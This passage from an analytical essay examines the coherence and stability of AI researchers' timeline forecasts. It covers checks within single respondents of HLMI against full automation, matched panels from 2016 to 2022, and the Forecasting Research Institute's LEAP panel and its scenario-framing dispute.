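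The medians of 20% and 80% add up to 100%. Someone who misread the question as dividing 100% between the two periods could give those answers and pass the check. Counting how many people gave pairs that add up to 100% would show whether this was common.

### Tasks that imply other tasks

HLMI covers everything human workers do, including folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, which is one of the survey's 39 tasks. A researcher who expects HLMI in 15 years and laundry-folding machines in 25 has therefore contradicted herself, or come close to it. Comparing each respondent's HLMI and task dates is potentially the largest consistency test across different questions in the survey, since most of the 1,714 people who gave a date for HLMI probably also gave dates for four tasks.

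Comparing a researcher's HLMI forecast with her task forecasts needs some care, because the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science and the task questions did not. If she gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and laundry 40%, she is coherent as long as she sees at least a 20% chance of a disruption, because an 80% chance of undisrupted science times 50% is 40%. Some tasks also limit how a machine may learn, such as beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Machines might outdo human workers at all paid work without being able to learn Go from so few games.

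Pairs within the 39 tasks are less useful. There are 741 possible pairs, and each respondent saw only six of them, so about 20 people gave forecasts for any particular pair, half of them in each format. If three of those 20 broke a rule, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

Few pairs of tasks are linked so strictly that one implies the other, either. For example, one task is to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes of play, and another is to outperform novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes. The first doesn't imply the second, though it sounds harder, because matching novices is not outperforming them, and the first system is allowed to train on other games while the second can't use game-specific knowledge. A researcher could therefore coherently predict that either will happen first.

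The link between one task and one occupation is clearer. If machines can do the whole job of an AI researcher, they can presumably also run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Probably about 80 people gave dates for both the task and the occupation.

Another check is to compare a respondent's date for HLMI with the date given by a straight-line projection of progress in her own area of AI. The projected date should not be later than her HLMI date, but this check is loose because she may expect progress to speed up.

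### The count that the public data allow

The anonymized answers to the 2022 and 2023 surveys are public. AI Impacts links to the 2022 data from its page on that survey. The 2023 data are available from AI Impacts and the Open Science Framework, an online repository where Grace and colleagues also posted the full questions. Adamczewski's open-source code comes with its source data.

Apart from counts of removed answers, published sources don't seem to report how often individual respondents gave incoherent answers. Adamczewski describes the distribution of answers to each question but doesn't check one person's answers against each other. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace lists inconsistent predictions among the survey's main limitations, but she means inconsistency between answers to different question wordings, which different people saw.

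For the FAOL block, the calculation is short. In the fixed-years format, an analyst takes each respondent's lowest probability among the five jobs at 10, 20 and 50 years, and marks the respondent as incoherent if her FAOL probability is higher at any of the three. In the fixed-probabilities format, the analyst takes the largest number of years among the five jobs and checks whether FAOL has a smaller one. The share of marked respondents is the violation rate. Several choices affect it:

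- The analyst should use the answers people typed. Two fitted gamma curves can cross even when every typed answer is in order, which would create violations that nobody committed.
- Someone who says "never" for both a job and FAOL is coherent, so the analyst should treat the two answers as a tie.
- Counting only gaps of at least 5 or 10 percentage points, as well as all gaps, would separate clear contradictions from loose rounding.

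The preprint describes its public file as already cleaned, so some of the people most likely to have misread the questions may be missing from it. Suppose cleaning removed 7% of the original group and 10% of the remaining respondents break the FAOL rule. The rate in the original group would be about 9% if none of the removed people broke the rule and about 16% if all of them did. The margin of error from chance is smaller, about 2 points for 774 people.

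The analyst could then shuffle the FAOL answers at random among the respondents in each format and count again. The shuffled rate shows how often the rule would fail if a person's FAOL date were unrelated to her dates for single jobs. If the real rate were close to the shuffled rate, many respondents would be confused in a way that the order of the group medians doesn't show. If the real rate were much lower, that would mean respondents kept their earlier answers in mind.

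## The same experts surveyed again at a later date

Most surveys of AI researchers reach different people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents several of them as a trend toward earlier dates for HLMI. This trend could arise because researchers change their minds or because different researchers respond. Suppose veterans expect HLMI in 60 years and newcomers in 20. If newcomers grow from a fifth of respondents to three fifths, the average forecast falls from 52 years to 36, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

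A matched panel surveys the same people at two or more dates. Its average moves only if its members change their answers, so it can separate changes in people's answers from changes in who responded. Comparing each person's answers also shows opposite changes that cancel out in the average.

### When a changed answer is reasonable

The rules of coherence apply to answers that a person holds at the same time. A researcher who in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and in 2019 gave it a 30% chance, has not broken these rules, because she had three more years of evidence. One who answered "30 years" in both surveys has moved her predicted date from 2046 to 2049.

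Coherence requires a person's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she is sure she will say 30% next year, she should say 30% now. But two answers from one person can't reveal a violation, because the survey doesn't record what she expected to learn.

People's answers also vary for no good reason, such as their mood that day. With only two dates, an analyst can't separate this noise from learning, but a third date helps. Write a person's answer at date *k* as her belief *b*ₖ plus noise *e*ₖ. Her two successive changes are then

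(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁) and (*b*₃ − *b*₂) + (*e*₃ − *e*₂)

The noise at the second date, *e*₂, is added to the first change and subtracted from the second. A researcher who believes 10% throughout but is gloomy on the second occasion might answer 10%, 25% and 10%, while one who learned something might answer 10%, 25% and 25%. If the noise is independent from one survey to the next and one change of belief doesn't predict the next, the covariance between the two changes equals minus the variance of the noise. Changes that tend to reverse are therefore a sign of noise, although new evidence can also reverse an earlier change of belief.

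### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

The first matched panel of this kind came from a survey that Baobao Zhang's team ran in late 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022). The team invited all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones in the same question format. The panel's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

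The team also surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. The 289 who forecast a similar milestone put its 50% date at 2060, against 2058 for all the 2016 respondents. (The 2016 figure differs from the published 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual curves in another way, taking the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve.)

The dates 2058 and 2060 are close, but they don't show that opinion stayed the same, because the new respondents saw an easier milestone. Theirs required machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the panel saw the 2016 definition, which covers every task. If opinion had not changed, the new respondents should have given a date earlier than 2058. So either expected dates had moved later, as they did in the panel, or respondents paid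 little attention to the definition.

The panel's 14-year shift was not statistically significant. In the team's two main tests, a shift this large in the panel's curve would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The results are less uniform when the panel is split by question format.

| HLMI question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 | 75 | 42 |
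| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 | 453 | 125 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 | 11,315 | 625 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% | 21% | 11% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% | 42% | 25% |

The forecasts of the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities format barely changed. Their median wait for a 50% chance fell by seven years over the three years between surveys, so the forecast date moved about four years earlier. The huge fall in their mean for a 90% chance could come from one person who answered around 300,000 years in 2016 and gave a more ordinary answer in 2019. The 22 people in the fixed-years format roughly halved their probabilities for 20 and 40 years ahead, so the later date for the whole panel seems to come mostly from them.

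Zhang and colleagues tested each format by ranking the changes in individual answers by size and checking whether increases or decreases dominated. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if answers had no real tendency to rise or fall, was 0.86 for fixed probabilities and 0.026 for fixed years. The usual correction for running two tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the fixed-years result narrowly misses.

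The study comes closest to reporting individual results in these tests. It does not give the number of people whose forecasts moved earlier or later, but the means set a minimum for how many moved later. The average probability of HLMI within 40 years fell by 17 points among 22 people, a total of about 374 points. Since no one's probability can fall by more than 100 points, at least four people must have lowered their answer, and all 22 may have.

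Surveying the panel again also didn't remove the contradiction between formats. In 2019, the median panelist asked in one format gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median panelist asked in the other gave it a 10% chance. Both groups had three years to reconsider, but each saw only its original format again.

The panel's average view of whether HLMI would be good or bad hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues scored the five long-run effects from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good) and weighted each score by the probability the respondent gave that effect. Among the 68 people who answered in both years, the average score was 0.48 in 2016 and changed by less than 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.18.

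Forecasts of narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, moved later in the panel (*p* = 0.04 in the fixed-probabilities format). This is weaker evidence that respondents changed their minds, because the question changed. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible for a leading lab, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public, which can only happen later. The published study describes changes to the milestone questions, including a switch from asking about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead to asking about 1, 5 and 10. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that the returning respondents received exactly the questions they had answered in 2016, which is true of the HLMI question but conflicts with the study's description of the milestone questions.

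Those who returned may also differ from those who did not. Only 14% of those who replied had studied as undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. The difference disappeared when the team considered several characteristics at once. With only 49 of the 352 people remaining, though, the panel could be unusual in ways that no one measured, such as having more members with a lasting interest in forecasting.

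### The 2022 panel

In 2022 AI Impacts set up a larger version of the same exercise. Alongside the main survey, it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 ESPAI or the 2019 survey. It asked them their old questions again and added some that matched Zhang's, so their questionnaire was slightly longer than the other respondents'.

No results from this panel appear to be public. AI Impacts describes the design on its page for the 2022 survey but gives results only for the respondents as a whole. Grace and colleagues compare the full 2022 and 2023 samples. The four venues added in 2023 are an unlikely explanation for that year's forecasts of earlier dates, because the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. But part of the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast could still come from turnover, since the researchers who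 publish at a conference change from year to year.

Some people may have answered in 2016, 2019 and 2022, which would give the three answers per person needed to estimate noise. If a quarter of the 49 matched panelists replied again in 2022, only about 12 people would have all three HLMI forecasts. That is too few for a useful estimate, though they would be the only AI researchers whose HLMI forecasts anyone could follow for six years.

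### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risk, began monthly surveys of its expert panel, LEAP, in June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

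In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in forecasts to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them. Forecasters gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each quantity, and the 49% reflects how far apart one person's estimates were in a single sitting. It doesn't mean that people's answers were unstable, since someone could give the same wide range every month. The institute has to ask the same question again to see whether answers are stable.

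It first did so in the eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The question is where AI will stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, a technology of the epoch, is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. Zvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes Silver's explanation that the scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each step up multiplies the impact.

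The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they gave about nine months earlier. Panelists divide 100% among the levels, and the institute averages the levels using these probabilities as weights. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

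The experts' average rating rose only slightly because individual increases and decreases nearly offset each other. Individual ratings changed by less than one point in 74% of cases, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points if the changes follow a bell curve. That is more than four times the average gain. About a quarter of the experts changed their ratings by more than the distance between electricity and agriculture on the scale.

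The 74% figure is also hard to interpret, because most ratings probably fall between 7 and 9, and a one-point band is wide relative to that range. If the panelists' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, two unrelated sets of ratings would fall within one point of each other about 74% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the figure for unrelated ratings would be 52%, and 74% would be evidence of stability. The institute's post doesn't report the standard deviation, so the correlation between each person's two ratings would be more informative than the share within one point.

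An expert can change her mind without changing her rating, because the rating is the same whether she is certain of level 8 or splits her probability evenly between 7 and 9. The share of matched experts whose most likely level was 8 rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them changed their most likely level.

None of this movement is incoherent, since AI changed a good deal in those nine months. The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the average of 264 changes with a standard deviation of 0.9 has a standard error of only about 0.06. Separating noise from learning will require asking the same question at least once more.

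### The dispute over three scenarios

Asking the same people many questions also lets researchers check their answers against each other, which became an issue in a November 2025 dispute over LEAP. One question in the first survey describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

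Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the slowest option already assumes a great deal of progress. Respondents may take this as a hint about what is reasonable and raise their forecasts. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied in the comments that the question asks which scenario is the best match, so someone expecting even less progress would still choose "slow". He added that other questions in the survey allow for very little progress or impact. If there were a large distortion, he argued, either it would affect those answers too, which he thought implausible, or critics should be able to show that they don't match the scenario answers.

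Tereick is right that a mismatch would be evidence, but comparing averages is not enough to find one. An analyst needs both answers from each panelist, and the two questions must be linked closely enough that some pairs of answers can't both be right. The rating of AI's impact is an obvious candidate, since it includes levels far below those in the scenarios. But it is about effects on society, while the scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. A panelist could be almost certain that AI will have little effect on society by 2040, which implies little effect by 2030, and still give only 28% to slow progress by 2030. She would not be contradicting herself, because she may expect capable systems that few people adopt.

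There is a further obstacle in what the scenario question asks for. Panelists did not give the probability of each scenario. They predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose it at the end of 2030. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average forecast of the vote is

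10% × 90% + 90% × 15% = 22.5%

This is almost the same as the 23% in the report, although she thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely. A skeptic could likewise predict few votes for "slow" because she expects her colleagues to be too impressed by AI. Her answer would then conflict with her other forecasts only if she had misread the question, as some people evidently did. One panelist, who also worked for the institute, admitted in the same discussion to misunderstanding it. By early December the institute had reworded its report to give the 23% as the expected share of panelists. The 2026 question on artificial general intelligence avoids part of the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that it exists.

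The scenarios might have influenced even a panelist whose answers matched perfectly. If she read them before the other questions, they could have raised all her answers together, and random order helps to detect this kind of carry-over. Bouchard replied to Tereick that nobody can measure a distortion with only one version of a question, just as nobody can measure a drug's effect in a trial without a control group. She pointed to the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which the survey team would have missed if they had asked about only one of them.

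An experiment could settle the point by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option for progress below the slow scenario. By Tereick's reasoning, "slow" already included anyone who expected so little progress, so the new option should reduce the share for "slow" and leave the share for "rapid" unchanged. If the forecasts for "rapid" fell, the lack of a lower option had been raising answers. LEAP is well suited to this experiment because its earlier answers would help to adjust for differences between the two halves. The experiment would measure the average distortion, but the paired answers would still be needed to identify which panelists contradicted themselves.

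Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, defended the question as one of many in a varied set and noted that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. He also wrote that LEAP was running its own framing tests and would share more about them. The institute does not appear to have published any results by August 2026, when the panel reached its tenth survey.
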